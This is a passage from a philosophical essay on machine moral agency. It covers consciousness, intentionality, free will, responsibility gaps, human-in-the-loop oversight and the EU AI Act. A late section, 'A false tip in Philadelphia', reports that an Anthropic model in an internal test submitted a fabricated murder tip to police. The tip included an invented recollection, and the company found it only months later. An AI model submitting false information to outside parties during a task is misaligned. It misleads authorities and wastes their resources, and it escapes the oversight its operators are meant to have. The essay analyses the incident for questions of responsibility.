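Gudmunsen discusses a different kind of objection, the Epistemic Challenge. It holds that people are competent at telling who is a moral agent but don't know who else is conscious, so consciousness can't be one of the conditions they apply.

One obvious reply is that people do seem to know that other humans are conscious. Another is that a concept can have a condition that is very hard to check, as murder requires intent to kill. Gudmunsen responds by limiting the challenge to non-humans, where knowledge of consciousness is lacking, and adds that there may be no definite fact about whether some animals are conscious.

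The limited version is weaker than it looks. Nobody has to find out whether a crab is conscious before concluding that it isn't a moral agent, because crabs plainly can't respond to moral reasons. People have never had to judge a non-human that met every other condition for moral agency, so they have never needed to ask whether consciousness is a condition too. A sophisticated machine could be the first case where the answer matters. The challenge does reveal a problem with requiring consciousness, because without a test for it nobody could ever tell whether such a machine was a moral agent.

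A language model's statements about its feelings are poor evidence of whether it has any, since it learned to write from people who describe theirs. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues instead used scientific theories of consciousness to list 14 properties that these theories treat as signs of it, such as a limited store of information that the rest of the system can draw on. They judged that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with these properties. The list is only as reliable as the theories behind it, and someone who thinks a system could have every property without being conscious will learn nothing about its consciousness from checking for them.

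### Intentionality

Intentionality, the property of being about something, can be original or derived. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, illustrates the difference with a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard and a thermometer that shows 22°C. The thought has *original*, or intrinsic, intentionality because it is about the dog whether or not anybody else interprets it. If there is no dog, the person is mistaken. The thermometer's display is about the temperature only because people read it that way, so its intentionality is *derived*, and if it is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken.

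Moral agency seems to require original intentionality. If a coordinator falls asleep on a control panel and her elbow sends a boat to the nursing home, she has not decided to help anyone, because nothing in her mind was about the boat or the residents. Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computers similarly lack the mental states that cause human action, above all a freely formed intention to act. She held that they do have intentionality, but that it comes from their designers and users. She concluded that computers are part of the moral world but are not moral agents.

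On this view, the relief robot's record of the failing generator is like a note on the coordinator's clipboard. But the robot acts on its record without anyone reading it, so it isn't obvious why the record should depend on people for its meaning.

Daniel Dennett doubted that there is a deep difference between original and derived intentionality, since natural selection "designed" human brains much as engineers design machines. He described three ways to predict what something will do. People take the *physical stance* when they use the laws of physics. They take the *design stance* when they rely on what the thing is for, such as by expecting an alarm clock to ring at seven. They take the *intentional stance* when they attribute beliefs and goals to it and expect it to act on them. Moor's example is a word processor that "believes" a word is spelled differently and "wants" to correct it.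 Dennett held that anything people can usefully and extensively predict from the intentional stance has beliefs and goals.

Semler points out that whether something has beliefs and desires depends on how useful the intentional stance has to be. If it is enough that people can take the stance, a volcano has beliefs and desires, because somebody can say that it wants to spew lava. If the stance has to be indispensable, even humans may not have them, because a complete theory of the brain might explain human behaviour without it. A plausible requirement between these two is that the stance makes explanations simpler while keeping them accurate in a wide range of situations.

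Semler argues that language models don't meet this standard. A person playing twenty questions picks an object and sticks to it. But each time a user asked a model to regenerate its final answer, it named a different object that fitted its earlier answers. Other researchers found that models decoded a simple cipher better when the hidden message was a common phrase, and sorted words better into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. The models' training to predict text helps explain these results, but attributing beliefs to them doesn't.

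This evidence dates from 2024 or earlier and may no longer hold. For example, a model that reasons before it answers can write down an object before the first question and check its answers against it. Some of the findings were never strong evidence that models lack beliefs, since people also find the alphabet harder to recite backwards, which doesn't show that they have no beliefs about it.

### What a belief has to do

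Functionalists, who define beliefs and goals by their causal role, don't need an observer to find the description useful. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit require a system to have three things before it counts as an agent:

1. states that represent how things are
2. states that specify how things should be
3. the ability to process both and to act when the world doesn't match the goal.

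Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, applies these conditions to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It has states that change with the position on the board and others that steer it towards winning, and it can combine them into moves, so it is an agent. Semler concludes that AlphaZero, a very similar program that also plays chess, has no mental states. If somebody introduced a new rule of chess, a person who kept breaking it and losing would soon change her beliefs, but AlphaZero would keep breaking it however many games it lost, because its learning ended with its training.

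Köhler and Semler largely agree about how these programs work, but disagree about whether a state that can't change after training is still a belief, which is a question of definition. The answer matters little here, because Köhler calls AlphaGo Zero only a *minimal* agent, in the same broad class as animals and young children. A system can satisfy List and Pettit's conditions without any idea of right and wrong. Gudmunsen thinks that moral agency requires intentionality, and that many artificial systems already have intentionality.

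Keshet rejects this for language models and gives several reasons. Developers train a model to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, so it learns how words go together but not what they refer to. A model trained only on text can relate words only to other words. Models that also process images often rely on text instead and describe things that aren't in the image. A model may also write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, then justify breaking them in another, without treating either statement as binding.

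Some of this depends on outdated or incomplete facts. Keshet writes that sampling, the random choice among possible next tokens, plays no part in training. That is true of the first stage, but afterwards models generate their own answers by sampling, and developers reward the good ones. Poor use of images also probably doesn't show that a model can't use them at all.

Keshet's argument also has a logical problem. Keshet describes models as mechanisms that turn inputs into probabilities, and infers that they don't deliberate. Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner compare this kind of inference to arguing that a piano can't produce harmony because it is only hammers hitting strings. A description can be complete at one level and leave out what matters at another. Keshet replies to functionalists that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But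 functionalists don't claim that it does, since they care about what happens between the inputs and outputs.

Researchers can examine what happens inside a model between its input and its output. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) cites an experiment by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models whose activity reliably tracked where places are and when events happened. A model might contain such a pattern without using it. In an earlier experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal record of the board. When they edited the record, the model began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board. Its predictions therefore depended on the record, and functionalists look for this kind of dependence.

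Keshet could still say that the board means nothing *to the model*. If meaning something to the model requires a felt point of view, then intentionality again requires consciousness and is just as hard to test.

### Free will

Free will sounds like the least likely of the three features in a machine that runs on fixed rules. But most philosophers are *compatibilists*, who think that people could have free will even if earlier causes determined everything they did. List's own definition is undemanding. Something has free will if it meets three conditions:

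- *Intentional agency*: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. Without the intention it wouldn't have acted, and with the same intention in similar circumstances it would have.

A sleepwalker who knocks over a lamp fails these conditions, and a competent adult who signs a contract normally meets them.

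A deterministic program seems to fail the second condition, because its exact state at one moment fixes its state at the next. List replies that possibilities depend on the level of description. "The robot has one boat and wants to save lives" is true of a vast number of exact states of its circuits. Some of them lead to the nursing home and others to the roof, so both are possible at the level at which people talk about choices. But the weather also meets this condition, since "low pressure and warm seas" may or may not lead to a storm. The condition therefore does little by itself to distinguish agents from other things, and the distinction depends mostly on the other two conditions.

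In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) applies these ideas to agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to act. One of the two case studies is Voyager, a program from 2023 that plays Minecraft, a computer game about gathering materials and building things. Given Voyager's situation, a language model proposes the next task and writes code to carry it out. It then uses the results in the game to correct the code, and stores whatever works for later use.

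Voyager meets the conditions fairly naturally. It pursues goals, such as collecting cactus, using information about where it is and what it is carrying. It could collect wood or sand instead. Its goal also affects what it does, because it would have written different code for a different goal.

The other case study is a fictional killer drone called Spitenik. Martela gives it the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, and concludes that it too meets all three conditions: it acts towards goals, makes real choices and controls what it does. A fictional drone can't show what real machines do, but it helps test the definition. Anyone who finds it absurd that such a weapon has free will should probably reject the definition rather than the description of the drone. The Debrief reports that Martela thinks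 the approach applies broadly to the AI systems behind popular language models, although the study covers only these two cases.

Martela argues that people have to assume agents like Voyager have free will if they want to understand and predict them. List uses a similar test to exclude simpler machines. A chess computer also compares options and picks the best, but people can describe it equally well as a rule that turns each position into the next one, so describing it as making choices adds nothing. Such a rule exists in principle for Voyager too, but nobody could use it.

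This makes free will depend, awkwardly, on how well people can explain machines. If researchers learned to trace every step of Voyager's processing, it would be odd to say that Voyager had therefore lost its free will. To avoid this problem, List suggests treating the usefulness of an explanation as evidence of free will, not as what free will consists in.

### Sampling and choosing

A language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, and Keshet's title is a reply to anyone who sees free choice in this. The model scores each possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Each token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to the power (score ÷ temperature), where the temperature is a number set by the operator.

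Suppose, to simplify, that the relief robot's model gives "nursing home" a score of 2 and "roof" a score of 1.

| Temperature | Nursing home | Roof |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 62% | 38% |

An operator who raises the temperature from 0.5 to 2 more than triples the chance that the boat goes to the roof, even though the flood hasn't changed. Keshet is right that this isn't choosing, and if anything it makes the robot's behaviour less like a decision.

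Martela's argument doesn't depend on randomness, and List says that a free choice can be entirely predictable. An operator can also remove the randomness by having the model always take the highest-scoring token. The process that produces the scores is a better candidate for a choice than the random draw. If the nursing home's score falls below the roof's because of a report that the generator is working again, the robot is responding to a fact that matters.

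Keshet accepts compatibilism and agrees that free will consists partly in responding to reasons, so the disagreement with Martela is narrower than it first appears. Keshet says that models follow statistical correlations instead of reasons, and that even models that write out several lines of reasoning pick among them by likelihood or a scoring rule. Researchers can test whether that is true of a given model's decisions.

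The other part of Keshet's account is *ownership*, which requires an agent to regard an action as its own and be able to stand by it or disown it. A model can do a little of this within a conversation. If a user shows it two conflicting statements it has made about promises, it can withdraw one and keep to the other for the rest of the exchange. A longer memory could extend this to later conversations, but Keshet would probably say the model was still only producing words about commitment.

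Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, set a similar requirement. They accept a compatibilist view of free will, on which an agent is free if its circumstances influence it in the normal way, and they grant that a machine might be highly autonomous. But they add that a moral agent must be aware of its capacity to decide and experience the decision as its own, which they think machines can't do. List separates free will from consciousness, because a being could control its actions without feeling anything, or feel free without controlling anything.

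Moor's reply doesn't depend on machines having free will. Moor supposed for the sake of argument that people have free will and robots don't, then asked what people need it for. A common answer is that humans are weak and selfish by nature and have to overcome temptation to act well. But an engineer could build a robot without such temptations, which would automatically make it more like an angel than people are.

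This is a good answer to the claim that a machine without free will couldn't act rightly. Parents would be happy to hire a babysitter who had never been tempted to leave early. It is a weaker answer when the question is moral credit, because people admire a recovering alcoholic who refuses a drink, but not somebody who refuses it because they dislike the taste. If a full ethical agent must deserve that kind of admiration, a robot without temptations may not qualify.

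### Which moral agent?

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different definitions of "moral agent". Semler collects several, including Vinit Haksar's, that moral agents are those whom others expect to meet the demands of morality, and Gary Watson's, that they can act competently in moral matters and are accountable for what they do. A relief robot that reliably sent its boats to the right places might meet Watson's competence requirement but not his accountability requirement. Someone who stressed competence would call it a moral agent and someone who stressed accountability wouldn't, even if they had seen the robot do the same things.

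Semler defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, roughly something that can act from moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Semler concludes that machines could in principle meet this definition without being conscious, but that the systems available in early 2025 didn't. Only the claim about those systems can go out of date as machines improve.

The choice of definition depends on what people need it for. A hospital considering a robot for triage needs to know whether it will notice a patient who is too ill to complain, and whether it will still put that patient first when others are shouting. For that purpose, tests of what the robot responds to are more useful than an answer about what it feels. But a patient may want to know whether anyone in the room cares about her, which those tests don't measure.

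## Making moral decisions without being a full ethical agent

A machine that feels nothing for its patients might still treat the right one first. Whether it would then have made a moral decision depends on an argument that Moor sketched and that the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn later defended in more detail. Written out in steps, it runs:

1. Some decisions turn on moral considerations, such as whose need is greater.
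2. In some areas, the parts of morality that a machine can process are enough to reach acceptable decisions.
3. Processing those parts doesn't require consciousness, intentionality or free will.
4. A machine that settles what happens by processing them has made the decision.
5. So a machine could make some moral decisions without being a full ethical agent.

The argument depends on the easily overlooked claim that settling what happens counts as deciding. Without that claim, the argument would show only that a machine can produce the same outputs as somebody who makes a moral decision, which few people deny.

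### Support for the premises

Even very simple machines face moral choices. In Misselhorn's example, a robot vacuum cleaner has a ladybird in its path. Killing an animal for no reason is wrong, so whether to steer around the ladybird is a moral question, though a small one. Ordinary robot vacuums can't take this into account, but researchers have tried to give a prototype an ethics module that can.

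A machine's decisions have to be judged one area at a time. Moor thought a robot, like a person, might do well in some situations and badly in others. He thought the most serious objection to robot ethics was that computers lacked common sense, which ethics depends on heavily. For example, a relief robot needs to know that people who say on the radio that they are fine may just be polite. Language models have greatly weakened this objection since 2009, but tests of whether they notice what matters in a messy case have given mixed results.

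Moor also wrote that a disaster relief robot might need to do only "well enough". What counts as well enough depends on the alternative. A robot that sent one boat in ten to the wrong place would be much better than a relief effort that misdirected one in four, but a poor replacement for a coordinator who rarely made mistakes.

Misselhorn's most developed claim is that a machine can do all this without the features of a full ethical agent. The best-known objection comes from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined sitting in a room and answering notes in Chinese by following a rulebook that matches symbols to other symbols. His replies make sense to the Chinese speakers outside, but he doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

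Misselhorn replies that even if Searle is right, a machine can have *quasi-beliefs* and *quasi-desires*. These function like beliefs and desires, but the machine doesn't feel them, and their meaning comes from programmers and users. Misselhorn adapts the term from Kendall Walton, who calls readers' pity for Anna Karenina a quasi-emotion because they feel it without believing she existed. By contrast, a machine's quasi-states lack the feeling. Misselhorn thinks they are enough for a *functional* moral agent, one that identifies moral considerations in a limited area and acts on them. They are not enough for moral responsibility, which Misselhorn thinks does require free will and intentionality.

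One possible objection is that the designers make the decision and the machine only carries it out. Misselhorn points to Go programs such as AlphaGo, which play far better than the people who built them and make moves those people can't anticipate. But unpredictability doesn't make something an agent, since a roulette wheel is unpredictable too. It seems more important that AlphaGo's move depends on the board position and on how promising each option is, and that only the program compared the options.

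### Whether the machine decides anything

Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, denies that a machine makes moral decisions just because it can process parts of morality. On this view, only full ethical agents are agents at all, and Moor's weaker "ethical agents" merely model moral behaviour or are things people use in morally charged situations. Wandmacher doesn't dispute Moor's argument that a machine might one day have everything full agency requires, but holds that nothing a machine does is a decision until it has all of it.

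This is hard to dispute for simple devices. In *Making Moral Machines*, a 2020 defence of building artificial moral agents, Formosa and Ryan concede that the word "agent" makes little sense for a kettle that can burn your hand. Misselhorn agrees that the watches and cash machines in Moor's two lowest categories have no real agency. It is less clear whether the relief robot has any.

Suppose a rescue robot's programmers chose the policy of helping those in the most danger first, and the coordinator switched the robot on and left it unsupervised. None of them had heard of the nursing home the boat went to. If the robot decided nothing, then nobody decided that the boat should go there. That is possible, since nobody decides where a river floods. But the boat, unlike a river, went there because thirty people were in danger, which is a reason to think the robot made a decision.

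Wandmacher could answer that the programmers made the decision when they chose the policy. Some policies do settle cases that nobody imagined. "No boats after dark" covers every boat, so a machine that enforces it adds nothing. "Most endangered first" leaves the machine much more to work out. People say that a judge decides a case even though a parliament wrote the law, and they say it more readily when the law is vague. How much somebody decides seems to depend on how much the policy left open. By that measure, the relief robot decides a good deal and a cash machine decides almost nothing.

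A different vocabulary would avoid the dispute. Brey (2014) prefers to call artefacts *moral factors* rather than moral agents, using the term for anything that contributes to a morally important outcome. Brey expects that some future robots may be able to deliberate about morality but will still lack important features of human agents. Fritz, Brandt and colleagues also oppose the growing habit of calling AI systems moral agents. They report that its defenders think the label is necessary for understanding what technology contributes when people and computers act together.

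In Brey's terms, the conclusion would be that a machine could determine where the boat goes by processing moral considerations, without any person making that choice. This wording avoids the word "decision" but keeps nearly everything that matters to the family on the roof. The word still matters somewhat, because people expect to be able to hold whoever makes a decision accountable.

### When nobody answers for the harm

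In 2004 Andreas Matthias gave this problem its usual name, the *responsibility gap*. Makers and operators normally bear responsibility for what a machine does because they control it. But a machine that keeps learning may follow rules its makers never wrote and couldn't predict. It then seems unfair to blame the makers, but there also seems to be no point in blaming the machine.

Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose a weapon kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. As Misselhorn reconstructs the argument, no human is responsible if three things are true:

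- nobody programmed the weapon to break the rules of war
- nobody could have foreseen that using it would lead to this
- nobody had control over it once the operation started.

Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because somebody should always be answerable for killing people in war.

The responsibility gap is a reason not to use these machines, but it doesn't support the view that they decide nothing. There is a gap only when a machine decides something that no person had decided. If the programmers had in effect decided to kill the surrendering soldiers, they would be responsible, and there would be no gap. Anyone who worries about responsibility gaps has therefore accepted most of the argument's conclusion.

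The exception is someone who thinks a choice is a moral decision only if whoever made it can be held responsible for it. A machine that can't be held responsible then can't make moral decisions, by definition. But people don't always use the term this way. A four-year-old who gives half her biscuit to a crying friend seems to have made a small moral decision, although nobody holds four-year-olds fully responsible for what they do.

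Responsibility gaps may also be rarer than Matthias and Sparrow feared. Someone who releases a machine knowing that it sometimes behaves unpredictably can foresee that it will do some harm, even without knowing what kind. Formosa and Ryan borrow a comparison with dog owners, who can be legally and even morally responsible for a bite that they didn't order and couldn't have prevented at the time.

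In some remaining cases, everybody took reasonable care and the robot still left the family to drown. Formosa and Ryan think regulation or convention can fill these gaps, for instance through a compulsory tax or insurance scheme for everyone who uses a self-driving car. They accept that this leaves what John Danaher calls a *retribution gap*. The relatives may want a particular person punished, and although a law can determine who pays, it can't make someone blameworthy who did nothing wrong.

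Moor replied that people could treat a faulty robot as causally responsible and repair or reprogram it, because a robot that is not a full ethical agent would have no rights that stood in the way. This is a sensible way to prevent another drowning, but it doesn't settle who is accountable for the first one. A worn brake cable is causally responsible for a crash in the same sense, and replacing it doesn't give the victim's family anyone to hold accountable.

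The philosopher Vincent Müller, writing for AI4Europe (2021), a European platform for AI research, thinks the idea of ethics *for* machines rests on a confusion. He considers a car with the rule "if there is a human on the road and the human is not moving, brake", which can be written in symbols as "if H = 1 and M = 0, set B = 1". A toaster can follow the same rule, with H meaning that the button has been pressed, M that the heat sensor is over its maximum, and B that the heating coils are on. Nobody thinks the toaster has an obligation to avoid burning the toast, and the car seems to have an obligation only because its rule is stated in words.

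Müller proposes an ethics without responsibility, taken from Aristotle's remarks about tools. A good machine contributes to people's happiness, just as a good knife serves its purpose well. If the machine doesn't, its makers have failed in *their* obligations.

The toaster example is a good reason not to read too much into a line of code, but it proves less about complicated systems. A brain cell also fires according to something like a rule, and that doesn't show that people never evaluate anything. Müller's proposal about who is responsible is compatible with the argument it seems to oppose, because a machine could decide where the boat goes while its makers and users are responsible for its decisions, much as a hospital is responsible for a trainee.

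### Whether anyone should build them

In 2019 Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins challenged machine ethicists to explain why anyone needs artificial moral agents. By these they meant robots that reason about morality without a person's input at the time, and about more than safety. They went through the usual reasons and found all of them wanting. Formosa and Ryan answered point by point, and these are the main exchanges:

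| Reason to build them | Van Wynsberghe and Robbins | Formosa and Ryan |
|---|---|---|
| They are inevitable, because robots will work where moral questions arise | Almost any machine can hurt somebody, and nobody wants a moral toaster | Some machines need moral abilities and others don't |
| They would prevent harm | Safe design does that, as when a sensor stops a lift door from closing on people | A safe robot won't push you into a river, but it won't pull you out either |
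| Complex machines are unpredictable | Restrict where they work, as AlphaGo can only play Go | Confining self-driving cars to special zones would leave more dangerous human drivers everywhere else |
| The public would trust them | People rely on machines but trust other people | It depends on the design, and a weapon that may hold fire near a child is *less* predictable than a bomb |
| They would decide better than people | This assumes objective moral truths, and people's own moral skills could waste away | A car can weigh considerations in a crash while a driver acts on instinct |
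| Building them teaches people about ethics | Study human psychology instead | The Andersons' program found a principle that experts followed but had never stated |

The dispute over safety is the most important, because if safe machines are enough, nobody needs moral ones. Critics of Winfield's robot, which let both of those it was meant to protect fall into the hole, said the remedy was to make it more capable, not more ethical. They were right about that robot, but any robot, however capable, may reach two drowning people with time to save only one. Formosa and Ryan add cases where safety conflicts with something else, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine. In all these cases, they think a machine needs moral abilities only if handing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

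In *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, Sison and Redín (2021) criticise both sides for arguing without an account of what a moral agent is. They take their own account from Aristotle, for whom a voluntary act has its origin in an agent who knows what he is doing. A machine gets its power, goals and instructions from outside, so its behaviour is closer to what Aristotle called forced. They conclude that van Wynsberghe and Robbins were right to reject artificial moral agents, but that their reasons don't go deep enough. They reject Formosa and Ryan's conclusion but welcome their advice to judge each use of AI in its context.

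They also reply to the claim that machines will inevitably face moral choices. A self-driving car has to choose whom to hit only if people have let it drive without anyone in control, and a law could forbid that, as laws forbid selling guns to children. This is correct, so "inevitable" is the wrong word. But it doesn't show that a ban would be better. If self-driving cars would save thousands of lives a year, as Formosa and Ryan expect, people would die because of the ban.

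The most useful part of Sison and Redín's account is Aristotle's distinction between acting (*praxis*) and making (*poiesis*). The point of making a chair is the chair, so it matters little whether a person or a machine made it. But the point of a generous act lies partly in the giver, so a donation made only for publicity is a different act from a generous one, even if the amount is the same. They put everything machines do under making, where the standard is skill, and reserve ethics for acting.

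Yet some decisions that people call moral look a lot like making. The coordinator sends the boat to get thirty people out of a building alive. Nearly all the value to them lies in being rescued, and they would gladly accept rescue from a machine. Visiting a dying friend is different, because sending a robot wouldn't achieve the same thing. The argument needs only decisions like the coordinator's. Sison and Redín could correctly say that her choice also makes her a better or worse person, but the residents of the nursing home don't need her to have that opportunity.

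Their case against machine agency is harder to assess because it rests on the view that living things have a soul that moves them from within, and they concede that nobody can verify this empirically. Someone who doesn't share that view has little reason to accept that a goal given to a machine from outside can never become its own.

None of these arguments about building such machines directly shows whether one *could* make a moral decision. Even if a robotic triage nurse would be excellent at triage, Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could still be right that nobody should build one.

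### Where people should still decide

Moor also distinguished between whether a machine can make ethical decisions and whether it should be allowed to. He pointed out that people seldom let other humans make their ethical decisions for them, so they have at least as much reason to hesitate over robots. Misselhorn proposes firm limits on the use of functional moral agents. These agents should promote people's autonomy, should not decide whether humans live or die, and should never be a way for humans to escape responsibility.

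Elder care is Misselhorn's preferred use for machines that make moral decisions, specifically for people who think clearly but can't manage at home alone. A care system has to decide how often to remind a woman to drink or take her medicine, and whether to call her daughter if she hasn't moved for some time. People differ on whether they would accept a health risk to keep their privacy. The system would therefore act as something like a moral prosthesis, learning each user's priorities and weighing values as she does.

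The machine doesn't have to be an outstanding moral judge for this to be permissible, because the user supplies the values, most of the consequences fall on her, and she can have the system removed. The case for delegating weakens as these things become less true. Someone with advanced dementia can't check whether the system still reflects what she cares about, and Misselhorn would not use it for people who can't make basic decisions about their own lives. It would also be wrong to force the system on anyone, or to let it replace a user's visitors.

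A machine might be very competent at using lethal force and still be the wrong thing to use. Even if it picked the wrong target less often than soldiers do, somebody would have to define in advance which people it may kill, and those people have not consented. Misselhorn also suggests, following Kant, that morality is a practice between beings who can demand reasons from one another. A soldier can, at least in principle, be made to face the family of the man he shot. Formosa and Ryan, who want artificial moral agents in many other settings, accept that worries about military robots may justify a complete ban on those designed to kill.

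Disaster triage falls between these two. It was Moor's main example of a job for an ethical robot, but Misselhorn's limits seem to rule it out because it is a matter of life and death. Both defenders of the argument think a machine could be competent in a limited area, but they disagree about whether one should be allowed to perform triage.

Misselhorn's reasons apply better to killing than to rescue. One worry is that a car programmed to minimise harm in a crash needs a formula for whom to injure, which is uncomfortably like a list of targets. A relief robot decides where to send too few boats, and some people will go without help whether a robot or a person decides. Misselhorn also observes that a driver may swerve to spare a child at an old man's expense, but that a law making every car do so would be age discrimination. That is a good reason for the public to examine a triage robot's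 rules before a flood. Hospitals' written protocols need the same examination, but we don't conclude from this that doctors shouldn't follow them.

The obvious compromise is to keep a person involved. Military planners distinguish systems with a human *in the loop*, who makes every important decision, from those with a human *on the loop*, who watches and can intervene, and those with no human control. Misselhorn doubts that supervision always works, because few people can stay alert for hours and then react within seconds. A coordinator who sees only "boat 12 to nursing home, high confidence" on a screen also has no basis for disagreeing. If she approves it and the family on the roof drowns, Misselhorn thinks it unfair for her to bear the full responsibility, since the programmers' algorithm largely determined the choice.

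So a human in the loop contributes to the decision only if she has information of her own, enough time, and the authority to say no. A coordinator could have all three with one boat and ten minutes, but probably not with two hundred boats. In that case, it would be more honest to admit that the machine is deciding and to concentrate on checking its rules, inputs and record.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

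On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder through their website. The model was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carrying them out. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, it wrote that it might have information and claimed, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area".

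Claude was instructed never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it wasn't forbidden to submit forms. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page didn't describe a suspect, and Claude left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic judged from the transcript that the model seemed to be producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anybody.

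The tip went to spam and never reached a detective. Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and told the police on October 7, who called the delay unacceptable. The company said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

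Moor and Misselhorn needn't describe this as a machine making a bad moral decision. Whether to send police a made-up memory of a murder *should* depend on moral considerations, such as the detectives' time and the feelings of the victim's family, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that Claude considered them. If it didn't, it was acting only as one of Moor's ethical impact agents, like the digital watch. Claude would very likely have said that false tips are wrong if somebody had asked, but it apparently didn't notice that it was writing one.

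Wandmacher would go further and deny that Claude decided anything. Oddly, that would mean nobody decided to send the tip, because nobody at Anthropic did either. They chose to let a model act on random live web pages, and the tip was a consequence.

Most of the theories agree on who is responsible. Müller would say the makers are. Sison and Redín would probably use Aristotle's idea of an act that is voluntary only in its cause. Their example is a man who takes the back seat of a self-driving car on a busy highway. He doesn't want to crash, but he is responsible if he does, because he chose what made a crash likely. Similarly, whoever chose the set-up would be responsible for misleading the police, even though nobody at Anthropic wanted to mislead them.

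Sparrow's three conditions lead to the same conclusion. Nobody programmed the model to send false tips, and nobody seems to have been supervising it closely enough to stop this one. But the result was foreseeable. A model that invents tasks for random pages and has permission to submit forms will eventually submit an invented story to someone who takes it seriously. So there was no responsibility gap. The company was responsible, and it took more than two months to find out what its model had done.

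Anthropic roughly followed Moor's remedy of reprogramming the machine, and the case shows the remedy's limits. Retraining Claude may prevent another false tip, but the police also wanted an explanation and stronger safeguards, which they could get only from people.

### Moor's categories and the EU's AI Act

Anthropic had both built and deployed the model, so there was little doubt about whom to ask. But often one company builds a system, another adapts it and a third uses it. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, compared Moor's four categories with the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 to examine whether the categories help to assign responsibility in such cases.

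The Act sorts AI systems by risk and sets duties for each level. Czyszczoń concludes that Moor's categories still help distinguish passive devices from machines that make decisions, but leave out too much for regulators. They describe a machine's internal properties, but not who uses it or for what. They also don't track how a system changes, so an update can alter its legal risk level without changing its Moor category.

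Czyszczoń therefore proposes to add three factors, each of which corresponds to a kind of duty in the Act:

| Factor | Duty |
|---|---|
| Complexity | Managing risks |
| Autonomy | Meaningful human oversight |
| Predictability | Making the system's workings interpretable and traceable |

A system that is complex, autonomous and hard to predict would need the strictest supervision. Judging a system by these traits is more practical than asking whether it is conscious, but Czyszczoń leaves the thresholds to later research. Without them, two regulators could rate the same system differently. The proposal also looks less useful for weapons than Czyszczoń suggests, because the Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

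The law depends little on the philosophical dispute. As adopted, the Act lists systems that set priorities for emergency services among its high-risk uses, so a European relief robot would fall under its stricter rules. Those rules would apply whether the robot was an explicit agent that weighed one group's danger against another's or a simple program that sorted calls by postcode. A chatbot that could discuss the ethics of triage but didn't dispatch help might face much lighter duties.

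The EU's revised product liability rules, which member states have to adopt by December 9, 2026, work in a similar way. They cover software and require a victim to prove only that a defective product caused the damage, not that anybody was at fault. In technically complex cases, courts can presume part of what the victim would otherwise have to prove. If a defect in the relief robot's software sent the boat the wrong way, the family's relatives could claim compensation from the manufacturer without anyone first settling whether the robot had made a decision.
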